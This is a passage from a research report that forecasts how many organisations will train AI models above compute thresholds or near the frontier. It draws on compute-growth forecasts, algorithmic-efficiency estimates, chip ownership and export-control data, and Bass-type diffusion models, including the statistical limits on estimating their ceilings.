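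It also cut the median cluster from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion. Growth from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030 is about 2.3 times a year, slower than the threefold annual trend the scenario is supposed to continue. The largest run in 2030 could therefore be several times smaller than Epoch AI's headline growth rate of 4.6 times a year implies.

Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis shows that this discrepancy has a limited effect on the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The analysis changed one input at a time from a low value to a high one and measured the effect on the count. Cluster cost had a significant effect, but a smaller one than the total number of models or the shape of the compute distribution. Using the distribution from 2010 instead of 2017 could change the count by a factor of two. Run length and chip efficiency had little effect.

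The assumed number of models near the largest run strongly affected the forecast in the early years but had little effect by 2030. In all three scenarios, the largest run is well above 10^26 FLOP after 2028, so by then most models that pass the threshold are far from the frontier. A forecast of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP in 2030 could therefore be accurate even if its assumption about the number of models near the frontier was badly wrong.

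### Comparing the results

The main results of the two forecasts are:

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

The ranges mean different things. Kumar and Manning give 90% intervals, so they put a 5% chance on the actual number falling below each range and a 5% chance on it falling above. Epoch AI's ranges run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one, and it gives no probability that the actual number will fall within them.

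Epoch AI's median reaches 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's median reaches 81, partly because Epoch AI assumes the largest training run will grow faster. Epoch AI also assumes that the field will release more notable models each year regardless of compute, whereas in Kumar and Manning's method the number of models can rise only if training compute grows or developers divide it into smaller runs. Neither forecast includes algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

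Epoch AI's forecast and Kumar and Manning's differ more on the number of models near the frontier than on the number above fixed thresholds. Epoch AI's median forecast for 2030 is 11 models that use more than 10% of the compute of the largest training run. With 11% annual growth, that implies six or seven in 2025. Kumar and Manning expect at least twice as many in 2025, and Epoch AI's median for 2030 is still below their forecast of 14 to 16.

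### How many developers can match the largest run?

The largest-model share limits how many developers can tie for the lead. If the largest run uses a fraction s of the year's training compute for released models, there can be at most 1 / s runs of that size. Kumar and Manning's range of 0.05 to 0.50 for s therefore gives a maximum of between 2 and 20 runs. The same maximum applies to the number of developers tied for the largest run that year, and the actual number will be lower if any developer trains two models of that size or if smaller models use some of the compute.

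Evidence from Epoch AI favours the lower half of that range. In its median scenario, total training compute is about five times the compute of the largest run, so the largest model's share is about 0.2 and the ceiling is five. Epoch AI estimates that the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is 0.37 of Kumar and Manning's total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP for that year, which leaves room for only two runs of that size.

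A direct count gives a similar answer. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), a forum post, lists five companies that had frontier training compute and were trying to build artificial general intelligence: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. It predicts that Google and OpenAI will keep that position in 2026 and that the other three plausibly will too. The post estimates that a frontier training system cost $5–7 billion in 2024 and $7–11 billion in 2025, and argues that companies without an impressive record in AI are increasingly unable to raise that much.

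The ceiling is much less useful for counting developers near the frontier. If the largest run takes half of the year's compute and every other run is a tenth as large, there is enough compute for ten more runs, making 11 in total. With a largest-model share of 0.05, the total is 191. The compute budget would therefore allow a very large number of runs near the frontier, and the forecasts are lower only because they are based on the assumption that run sizes will be distributed roughly as they were in the past.

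That assumption may fail if the leading companies' share of compute grows. Dean expects the two or three largest AI companies each to use 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% in early 2025. Suppose the largest-model share starts at 0.16 in 2025 and grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, like the leading company's share of world compute in Dean's forecast. It then reaches 0.36 in 2027, the number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest run falls from 14 to 6, and the ceiling on runs of the largest size falls from six to two. Dean predicts this concentration along with the growth rate for compute, but Kumar and Manning's method leaves it out.

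### From models to developers

Dividing a number of models by the average number of models per developer gives the number of developers. Epoch AI's data give two rough values for this average. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 models from 12 developers, or 2.75 each. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's database, has a chart for 2025 that attributes 90 notable models to 20 organisations, or 4.5 each.

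The table applies both ratios to the published forecasts of model counts. The resulting developer counts are illustrations, because nobody has fitted this conversion to data or tested it. Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios are in brackets.

| Forecast | Models | Developers at 2.75 models each | Developers at 4.5 models each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 165 (103–306) | 60 (37–111) | 37 (23–68) |
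| Above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 81 (45–148) | 29 (16–54) | 18 (10–33) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 (Epoch AI) | 235 (61–528) | 85 (22–192) | 52 (14–117) |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run, per year, 2025–2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 14–16 | 5–6 | 3–4 |
| Above 10% of the largest run in 2030 (Epoch AI) | 11 (3–56) | 4 (1–20) | 2 (1–12) |

The estimated number of developers depends far more on the choice of threshold than on the choice of ratio. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts convert to between 18 and 60 developers for the fixed thresholds, but only three to six for the moving threshold.

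The fixed-threshold figures are probably too high, because the ratio of models to developers rises with time. When a threshold is new, each developer past it has usually released only one such model. Epoch AI lists only two models above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the ratio was one model per developer. For the 10^25 threshold, the ratio had reached 2.75 about two years after GPT-4 became the first model to pass it. By the end of 2028, almost four years will have passed since Grok-3, and the developers that crossed 10^26 FLOP early will have had time to release many more models at that level.

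The median of 81 models doesn't require any new developers. If each of the nine developers that were within a year of the leader in May 2026 trained three models above 10^26 FLOP a year, they would have 81 after three years.

The number of models also varies widely between developers. OpenAI has eight of the 33 models, Google six and Anthropic five, while the other nine developers have 14 between them, or about 1.6 each. Dividing by the average of 2.75 therefore gives too few developers if most future models come from newcomers like those nine, and too many if most come from the three companies that already release the most. Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 are similarly uneven. OpenAI had 19 notable models, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, together more than half of the total for all 20 organisations.

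Neither ratio matches exactly what the forecasts count. Epoch AI's forecast counts only models with a new training run, but the list of 33 includes separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which Epoch AI thinks were probably both built on another large model. Leaving them out lowers the ratio to about 2.6. Stanford HAI's tally covers notable models of every size, not just large ones, and can credit one model to several organisations.

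The best ratio for models near the frontier would be the number of such models each developer trains in a year. Epoch AI's conservative scenario comes closest to estimating this. In it, one or two developers keep investing at the highest level and together produce three models a year, or 1.5 to 3 each. Dividing Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 models by that ratio gives 5 to 11 developers, somewhat more than the table does. The conversion supports only a rough range of 3 to 11 developers.

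Fixed-threshold forecasts also miss some developers. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. Counts of models above 10^26 FLOP will have similar gaps once the largest training runs use 100 to 1,000 times that much compute. The missing models are likely to come disproportionately from small developers, whose work attracts fewer users and citations. Omitting these models makes the number of developers inferred from a model forecast too low, while repeat releases by the same developers make it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

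A forecaster could avoid converting model counts into developer counts by projecting the compute each developer can use, assuming what fraction goes into its largest run, and counting the developers whose largest run is above a threshold. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* tracks the compute available to the leading developers, including what they rent from others. This method would work best for the developers already on that list. Newcomers are harder to forecast because, by Epoch AI's estimate, the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. A new developer could in principle rent enough of the rest for a large run, if it could outbid the current users, who are cloud customers and companies running recommendation systems.

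## How does the falling cost of a capability change the number of developers?

Training a model to a level of capability that someone has already reached gets cheaper every year, so the number of developers at or above that level grows. But training the best model of the day gets more expensive, which can reduce the number of developers at the frontier.

### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys computing operations, and operations produce performance:

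performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h depends on hardware prices and f_a on the quality of the algorithms. Both improve over time. For example, training a model to correctly classify 93% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

As efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more organisations can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model (the performance effect). If a new capability requires a level of performance that nobody can yet afford, efficiency gains let the largest spender reach it first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually a university group, by which time the largest spender has a much better model.

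*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already described both effects for training data. In one of its models, a better algorithm has the same effect as multiplying every firm's dataset by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of firms unchanged. Pilz and colleagues applied the idea to spending on compute.

Followers can catch up with the leaders if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which extra spending gave the leaders almost no improvement. General-purpose models show no such ceiling yet. The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

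### From budgets to a number of developers

To turn this account into a count, a forecaster also needs to know how training budgets vary between organisations. Pilz and colleagues don't estimate that. A simple assumption is that the number of organisations with a budget above b follows a power law:

N(b) = K × b^(−a)

K sets the overall number of organisations, and the exponent a sets how quickly that number falls at larger budgets. If a is 1, ten times as many organisations can spend $100 million as can spend $1 billion.

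Now let every budget grow by a factor h each year, while the cost of the chosen level changes by a factor c. An organisation can afford the level next year if its budget this year is at least c/h of this year's cost. Therefore

next year's count = this year's count × (h / c)^a

Nobody has fitted this formula to AI developers, and the following inputs are invented. Suppose a is 1 and budgets double each year, so h is 2. If the cost of a fixed capability falls to a third each year, c is 1/3 and the number of developers grows sixfold a year. Twelve developers would become 72 after one year and 432 after two, with growth continuing until the supply of organisations runs out. If the cost of reaching a moving frontier triples each year, c is 3, and 12 developers would become 8 after one year and about 5 after two.

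The number of developers rises if budgets grow faster than the cost, and falls if they grow more slowly. The exponent a affects only how fast it changes. The number at the moving frontier falls from 12 to about 10 and then 8 if a is 0.5, and from 12 to 5 and then 2 if a is 2.

The moving-frontier calculation breaks down after seven years, when it gives fewer than one developer, even though at least one must be setting the frontier. This happens because it assumes that every organisation's budget grows at the same rate. The leader's budget has to keep up with the cost of the frontier, so h is best read as the growth of the followers' budgets.

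The same inputs give a follow-on lag. If the leader's budget is B and a follower's is b, and both grow by h, then

lag in years = ln(B / b) / ln(h / c)

If h is 2 and c is 1/3, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches a given capability level 2.6 years after the leader.

### How fast does a capability get cheaper?

Part of the fall in cost comes from chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times more performance each year since 2023. The rest comes from better algorithms and data, usually called algorithmic progress, and estimates of that vary widely.

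One way to measure the fall in cost is to pick a capability level and see how much less compute later models needed to reach it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed so far to reach each level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes similar comparisons and also fits a statistical model to compute, dates and test scores. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead reports training experiments on small models and extrapolates to larger ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects many of these results and adds its author's guess.

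| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.2× | |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6× | 2–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10× | 2–400× |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, median capability level | 16× | |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | |

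Figures in policy documents differ just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6× a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, gives 3–60×.

Estimates of progress from direct comparisons can be badly wrong because they depend on so few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

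MIRI's estimate is the most relevant to followers because it concerns catching up with a known level of capability. However, it tracks the most efficient model at each date, and a typical follower will be less efficient. The weighted average also depends on its author's subjective choice of weights.

Followers with small budgets may also gain less because some innovations help more in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If the advantage of other important innovations also grows with scale, much of the measured progress came from running larger models, and an organisation that can't afford large runs won't get all of it. This evidence is thin, because the experiments used at most 10^18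 FLOP and the headline results are for runs 100,000 times larger.

If software progress is 2× a year, it and the chip trend together cut the cost of a fixed capability to about a third each year, as in the invented example. If software progress is 10× a year, the cost falls to a fifteenth. The example is therefore at the slow end of the estimates.

### How fast does the frontier get more expensive?

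Epoch AI's dashboard puts growth in frontier training costs at 3.5× a year, but other estimates are lower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9× a year between 2019 and 2025, and cites an estimate of 2.4× for total training costs. The second figure is higher because training runs got longer and research staff took a growing share of spending. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run to date, which by July 2026 was roughly ten times that of GPT-4, an increase of only about 2× a year.

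The growth of followers' budgets is the least certain input. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending grows 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, but those are leaders. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. No comparable series exists for organisations with smaller budgets, whose spending growth determines whether the number of developers rises or falls.

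The next table gives the factor by which the count changes each year for several combinations, with a set to 1. The costs and two of the growth rates are close to published estimates, but the results are illustrations because they depend on the assumption that those growth rates apply to every follower.

| Threshold | Yearly change in cost | Budgets grow 1.7× | Budgets grow 2× | Budgets grow 3× |
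|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, slow software progress | Divided by 3 | 5.1 | 6 | 9 |
| Fixed, fast software progress | Divided by 15 | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| Moving, slow cost growth | Multiplied by 2 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Moving, fast cost growth | Multiplied by 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

The number of developers who reach a fixed threshold rises in every column, and only the speed of the rise is uncertain. The number who reach the moving threshold could rise or fall.

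The record since GPT-4 suggests that the fixed-threshold results are far too high. Three developers had matched GPT-4 by May 2024. Sixfold growth each year would have raised that number to 18 by May 2025 and 108 by May 2026, but the actual numbers were 9 and 12. Untested models could hardly account for the difference. The exponent would have to be about 0.4 to fit the actual numbers.

Lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason more organisations haven't matched GPT-4. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If the cost of matching it fell threefold a year, it was under $4 million by 2026, and far more than 12 organisations can afford that. The formula counts organisations that could pay for a training run, but many of them have no reason to, since they can download an open-weight model and may never earn the money back. Others lack the staff.

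### Who has the compute?

Paying for compute is a much more serious obstacle at the frontier itself. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But a frontier developer can rent its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for almost all of theirs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates AI chip use rather than ownership, in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The figures are for December 2025 and include chips used for research, training and serving customers.

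| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

As a crude check on the exponent, OpenAI's median compute is 2.8 times that of the fifth developer on the list, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5. Five developers are far too few to establish a power law, and total compute is only a proxy for training budgets. But if the estimate is roughly right, the number of developers near the top is quite sensitive to the gap between budgets and costs.

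The leaders may also leave less compute for others. In an illustration from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. On those assumptions, the compute available to everyone else grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only about 1.3-fold in the fifth. The leaders' demand has already pushed up the hourly rent of AI chips, by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

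### Could only five companies reach the frontier in 2026?

*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, the forum post that named five companies with frontier compute, based its argument on cost and time. It used OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 Nvidia chips and a gigawatt of power, as the minimum frontier system for 2026. Such a site would cost $35–45 billion, or $30–35 billion for a company that extended its 2025 system. Construction would take about a year, so any contender for 2026 had to start almost at once. Google and OpenAI aside, the post expressed doubt about whether xAI could raise the money and whether Anthropic's partner Amazon had started to build. It identified no sixth contender, apart from a tiny chance that Huawei would solve its chip supply problem in time to equip a Chinese developer.

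The cost estimate held up well. Epoch AI now puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

The doubts about xAI and Anthropic now look too pessimistic. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The Abilene minimum is about 1 million by the post's conversion rate. Anthropic secured compute largely by renting it. In 2026 it agreed to take over all of xAI's older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. However, Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, so its case is weak evidence about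 newcomers.

No other company is known to have matched the five developers, but nobody has ruled it out. Epoch AI's estimates cover only those five, and Epoch AI says it knows little about Microsoft's and Amazon's own efforts. The totals also don't show how much compute Google or Meta put into any one training system.

The same five were also the only developers within six months of the best model in May 2026. Nine were within a year of it, and the other four were Chinese companies that the post had left out. The argument was therefore about right for the number of companies that can pay for the largest systems, but would have been a poor forecast of how many could stay within a year of the leader.

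### Secrecy and staff

The formula applies the same efficiency gains to every organisation at the same time, but leading developers have become less willing to share theirs. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but published almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs.

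A constant delay in learning new algorithms lowers the number of developers without changing its growth rate. If followers learn each algorithm a year late and algorithms improve threefold a year, followers always pay three times as much as they would without the delay. With an exponent of 1, the number of developers is then a third as large at every date, but it grows just as fast. The growth would slow only if the delay lengthened.

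Secrecy doesn't guarantee that the inventor benefits, either. A reply to the forum post gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised $2 billion and was rumoured to be working on models that keep learning while in use. Even if the research succeeded, the company would need at least a year to build a frontier system, and competitors that already had the compute might copy or rediscover the idea first.

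Better algorithms and chips don't automatically reduce staff costs. Suppose a hypothetical model needs $100 million of compute and $50 million of researchers' time. If compute costs fall threefold each year, the total falls from $150 million to $61 million after two years. That is a factor of 2.5, compared with 9 for compute alone. With budgets doubling every year and an exponent of 1, the number of developers grows about tenfold over the two years, instead of the 36-fold it would grow if compute were the only cost.

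An organisation also cannot always hire the staff it needs, even with plenty of money. Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its models fell behind that year, and it offered top researchers very large pay packages to catch up.

### Chip supply and export controls

Chinese developers can buy less computing power than their budgets in dollars suggest. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and domestic chips cost more for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the cost implied by the forum post's figures for Abilene. The software for Chinese chips is also less reliable, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*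 predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

More money would not quickly remove this limit, because Huawei is short of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling of finished chips is easier to document. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, about half the cost of the Horinger site.

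A change in US export policy could affect China's supply of computing power more than several years of domestic investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A forecast of the number of developers needs separate assumptions for China, because the cost of reaching the frontier there depends partly on US export policy.

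### Distillation

Some Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed close to the frontier with much smaller revenues. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If training budgets were in the same proportion, the average Chinese firm's budget would be a thirtieth of the average for those two. The lag formula would then put it less than a year behind only if h / c were above 30, which would require software progress of about 10× a year even with budgets doubling annually. Revenue is a rough guide, since Alibaba can pay for training out of its other businesses, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

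One possible explanation is distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Microsoft trained its Phi models on textbook-style material that GPT-3.5 had generated, and they performed as well as models about twice their size. Estimates of a distilled model's training compute normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may therefore come from followers using models that the leaders paid to train.

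It is less clear how much distillation contributed in any particular case. Epoch AI thinks it probably helped DeepSeek come close to o1 within months, but notes that some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

Distillation increases the number of followers more than the number of leaders. It makes an existing capability cheaper to reproduce, but doesn't by itself let a developer surpass the best model it can learn from. It also requires access to that model's outputs, so a leader can deny followers the saving by keeping its best model internal. A developer that trains its own model through distillation still meets the definition of a frontier developer, but it may need a competitor to keep selling access in order to stay near the frontier.

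Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, expects small, efficient and open-weight models to make the need for a large compute budget much less of a barrier. He cites an estimate that the cost of a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. This estimate concerns capabilities that already exist, so it is compatible with only five companies being able to afford the largest systems. Kembery also doubts that cheaper training will always bring in more developers, because better frontier models might make small models either easier to build or less financially worthwhile.

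## Can models of how technologies spread predict the number of developers?

Most organisations that could afford to match GPT-4 have never tried. Marketing researchers face a similar problem, since most people who can afford a new product don't buy it at once and some never do. Their models usually leave out cost and describe how adoption by some people leads others to adopt. A forecast of the number of frontier developers would count an organisation as an adopter once it had trained an AI model at or above a given level.

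### The Bass model and its relatives

Frank Bass published the best-known of these models in 1969. Let F be the fraction of eventual adopters that have already adopted, which leaves 1 − F still to come. Everyone who has not yet adopted has the same hazard rate, or chance per unit of time of adopting now. It has two parts. The constant p covers adoption independent of what others do, and qF covers imitation, which grows as more people adopt. Multiplying the hazard rate by the fraction still to come gives the speed of adoption:

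dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The number of adopters is m × F, where m is the ceiling, the final number of adopters.

As an illustration with invented inputs, let m be 40, p be 0.02 a year and q be 0.5 a year. Once 8 organisations have adopted, F is 0.2 and each of the other 32 has a hazard rate of 0.12, so new adoptions occur at a rate of 3.8 a year. At 20 adopters, the hazard rate is 0.27 and the adoption rate is 5.4 a year. At 32 adopters, the hazard rate rises to 0.42, but only 8 organisations have yet to adopt, so the adoption rate falls to 3.4 a year. The total number of adopters therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time.

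Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of Bass-type models, give the exact solution for a process that starts with no adopters:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

New adoptions peak at time ln(q/p) / (p + q), which is 6.2 years in the example.

If p is zero, only imitation remains and the Bass model becomes the logistic curve. With n adopters so far and a growth rate r,

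dn/dt = r × n × (1 − n/m)

Someone has to adopt before this process can start, because nobody imitates an empty field. Growth is fastest when n is half the ceiling. The Gompertz curve replaces the last factor with a logarithm:

dn/dt = r × n × ln(m/n)

The Gompertz curve grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic curve, and then slows down over a longer period. The choice between the two curves matters even when the data are good. If growth in the number of developers peaked when there were 10 of them, the logistic curve would imply a ceiling of 20 and the Gompertz curve a ceiling of 27.

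### What the parameters would mean for AI developers

For AI developers, p would measure entry by organisations that would have trained such a model whether or not others had. DeepMind's Gopher comes close, since DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3 became public. A state programme started for military reasons would be another example.

The parameter q would cover everything that makes entry more likely once others have succeeded, such as published methods, experienced staff changing jobs, and proof that an approach works. The developers that quickly followed o1-preview are a good example of imitation. However, the Bass model gives every adopter the same influence, and it is hard to believe that the twelfth developer to match GPT-4 would encourage others as much as OpenAI did.

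The ceiling m is the number of organisations that will ever reach the level. It is smaller than the number that could afford to, and it can change over time. Cheaper training may bring in organisations that had no reason to try before, while good open-weight models may leave others with no reason to try.

No published study seems to have fitted any of these curves to the number of AI developers. *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) reviews quantitative work on how AI spreads and lists no study that counts developers. It does list a Bass model of AI-related patents in the United States and an epidemic-style model of AI adoption among more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Another study found that staff and students at an American university took up AI 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks for the spread of innovations.

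Those results mostly concern users of AI and don't carry over to developers. AI could gain a million users without gaining a developer, and the number of developers could even fall if a popular service drove out its competitors.

### Why early counts don't fix the ceiling

A forecaster using one of these curves would have to estimate its ceiling from the developers that have reached the frontier so far. The table shows three logistic curves with invented inputs, each starting with two developers.

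| Years elapsed | Ceiling 30, growth rate 0.7 | Ceiling 200, growth rate 0.7 | Ceiling 200, growth rate 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 28 | 22 |
| 6 | 25 | 80 | 59 |

After two years, ceilings of 30 and 200 give 6.7 and 7.9 developers, a difference that one missing test score could hide. After six years they give 25 and 80. The ceilings are even harder to tell apart early on because the forecaster doesn't know the growth rate either. In the last column, a slightly lower growth rate with the higher ceiling matches the first column almost perfectly for two years and differs by only one developer after three.

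By the end of May in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the number of developers that had matched GPT-4 was 3, 9 and 12. A logistic curve has three unknowns (its starting value, growth rate and ceiling), so exactly one passes through these three counts, and no data are left to test it. That curve has a ceiling of about 13, as does the Gompertz curve through the same points. But the count of 12 is a minimum, since many models have no score. The table repeats the calculation with higher hypothetical counts for 2026 and the same counts for the earlier years.

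| Developers at GPT-4's level in May 2026 | Logistic ceiling | Gompertz ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (actual count of scored developers) | 13 | 13 |
| 14 | 16 | 19 |
| 16 | 20 | 30 |
| 18 | 27 | 59 |

Six developers without a score would be enough to raise the ceiling from 13 to 27 or 59, depending on the curve, so none of these numbers is a usable forecast.

### How late does the final number become predictable?

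Better statistics can't remove most of this uncertainty. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, proved a lower limit on the error in any unbiased estimate of the ceiling, meaning an estimate that would be right on average if the process could run many times. They studied a version of the Bass model in which adopters arrive one at a time at random intervals. If n adoptions have occurred so far, the expected squared error, as a fraction of the squared ceiling, is at least of the order of

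m² / n³

The error is therefore small compared with the ceiling only when n is much larger than m^(2/3), because the ceiling affects the data only by slowing growth. When few have adopted, almost all eventual adopters are still to come whether the ceiling is 30 or 200, so the time until the next adoption contains very little information about which it is.

A forecaster must wait longer for a good estimate when imitation dominates than when more developers enter independently. If p/q is no larger than roughly 1/m, enough adoptions for a good estimate have occurred only about two-thirds of the way to the moment when adoption is fastest. If p/q shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the ceiling m grows, enough have occurred one-third of the way there.

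The theorem applies only when the adoptions are the sole evidence. It also assumes that the forecaster already knows q and the initial rate of independent entry (p × m), which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The result holds in the limit where the ceiling becomes very large and the adoptions seen so far remain a small fraction of it. An industry with 12 developers at GPT-4's level is far from that limit.

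The proof, however, contains a formula that works for a ceiling m of any size. The wait between the i-th adopter and the next adds (i / (m − i))² to a sum S, and the standard error (a measure of typical error) of any unbiased estimate of m is at least m / √S. The following table applies this formula to an invented industry with a true ceiling of 30 and one developer at the start.

| Developers so far | Smallest possible standard error | As a share of the ceiling |
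|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28 developers | 94% |
| 15 | 18 developers | 58% |
| 20 | 9 developers | 29% |
| 24 | 5 developers | 16% |

With data on 12 developers, the typical error in estimating the ceiling would be nearly as large as the ceiling if the true value were 30, and at least 8.5 times the ceiling if it were 200. A low ceiling is easier to recognise. If the ceiling were 13, the arrival times of the first 12 developers could estimate it to within about 14%, because growth would have nearly stopped. Even then, the forecaster would have to know that the slowdown was real and not a result of missing test scores.

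Baek and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon product reviews, as a stand-in for purchases, and on US data on doctor visits for flu-like illness. They treated the estimate from each complete series as the truth and compared it with estimates from earlier data. As the number of observations grew, the errors fell roughly as the theorem predicts, even though real purchases and epidemics don't follow the models exactly.

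The flu data also show how much the accuracy of forecasts depends on knowing the ceiling. Two-thirds of the way to the peak of a flu season, about half of the forecasts of the peak number of patients were wrong by more than 50%, and at the peak about 40% still were. When Baek and colleagues gave the model the final ceiling in advance, almost 90% of the forecasts made at the two-thirds point were within 50% of the actual number.

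That suggests a way around the limit, since the theorem doesn't cover forecasters with outside information about the ceiling. In the spring of 2020, the same researchers forecast Covid-19 infections in parts of the United States. They estimated the ceiling in regions where new infections had already peaked, then used regional characteristics to extrapolate to regions at an earlier stage of the epidemic. When the target date was far off, these forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts based on each region's own infections.

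For AI, older capability levels could serve as the early regions. The number of developers that eventually trained a GPT-3-like model might indicate how many will match GPT-5. But nobody has a complete count for GPT-3's level, and knowing which organisations could train a 10^23 FLOP model is a poor guide to which will pay for a run thousands of times larger. A forecaster could also set the ceiling by listing the organisations with enough money, chips and motivation, but the forecast would then depend much more on that list than on the curve.

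### From one hazard rate to many

The Bass model assigns the same hazard rate, p + qF, to every organisation that has not yet reached a given level. This simplifies the arithmetic but treats a regional software firm and a cloud company with a million chips as equally likely to reach it next.

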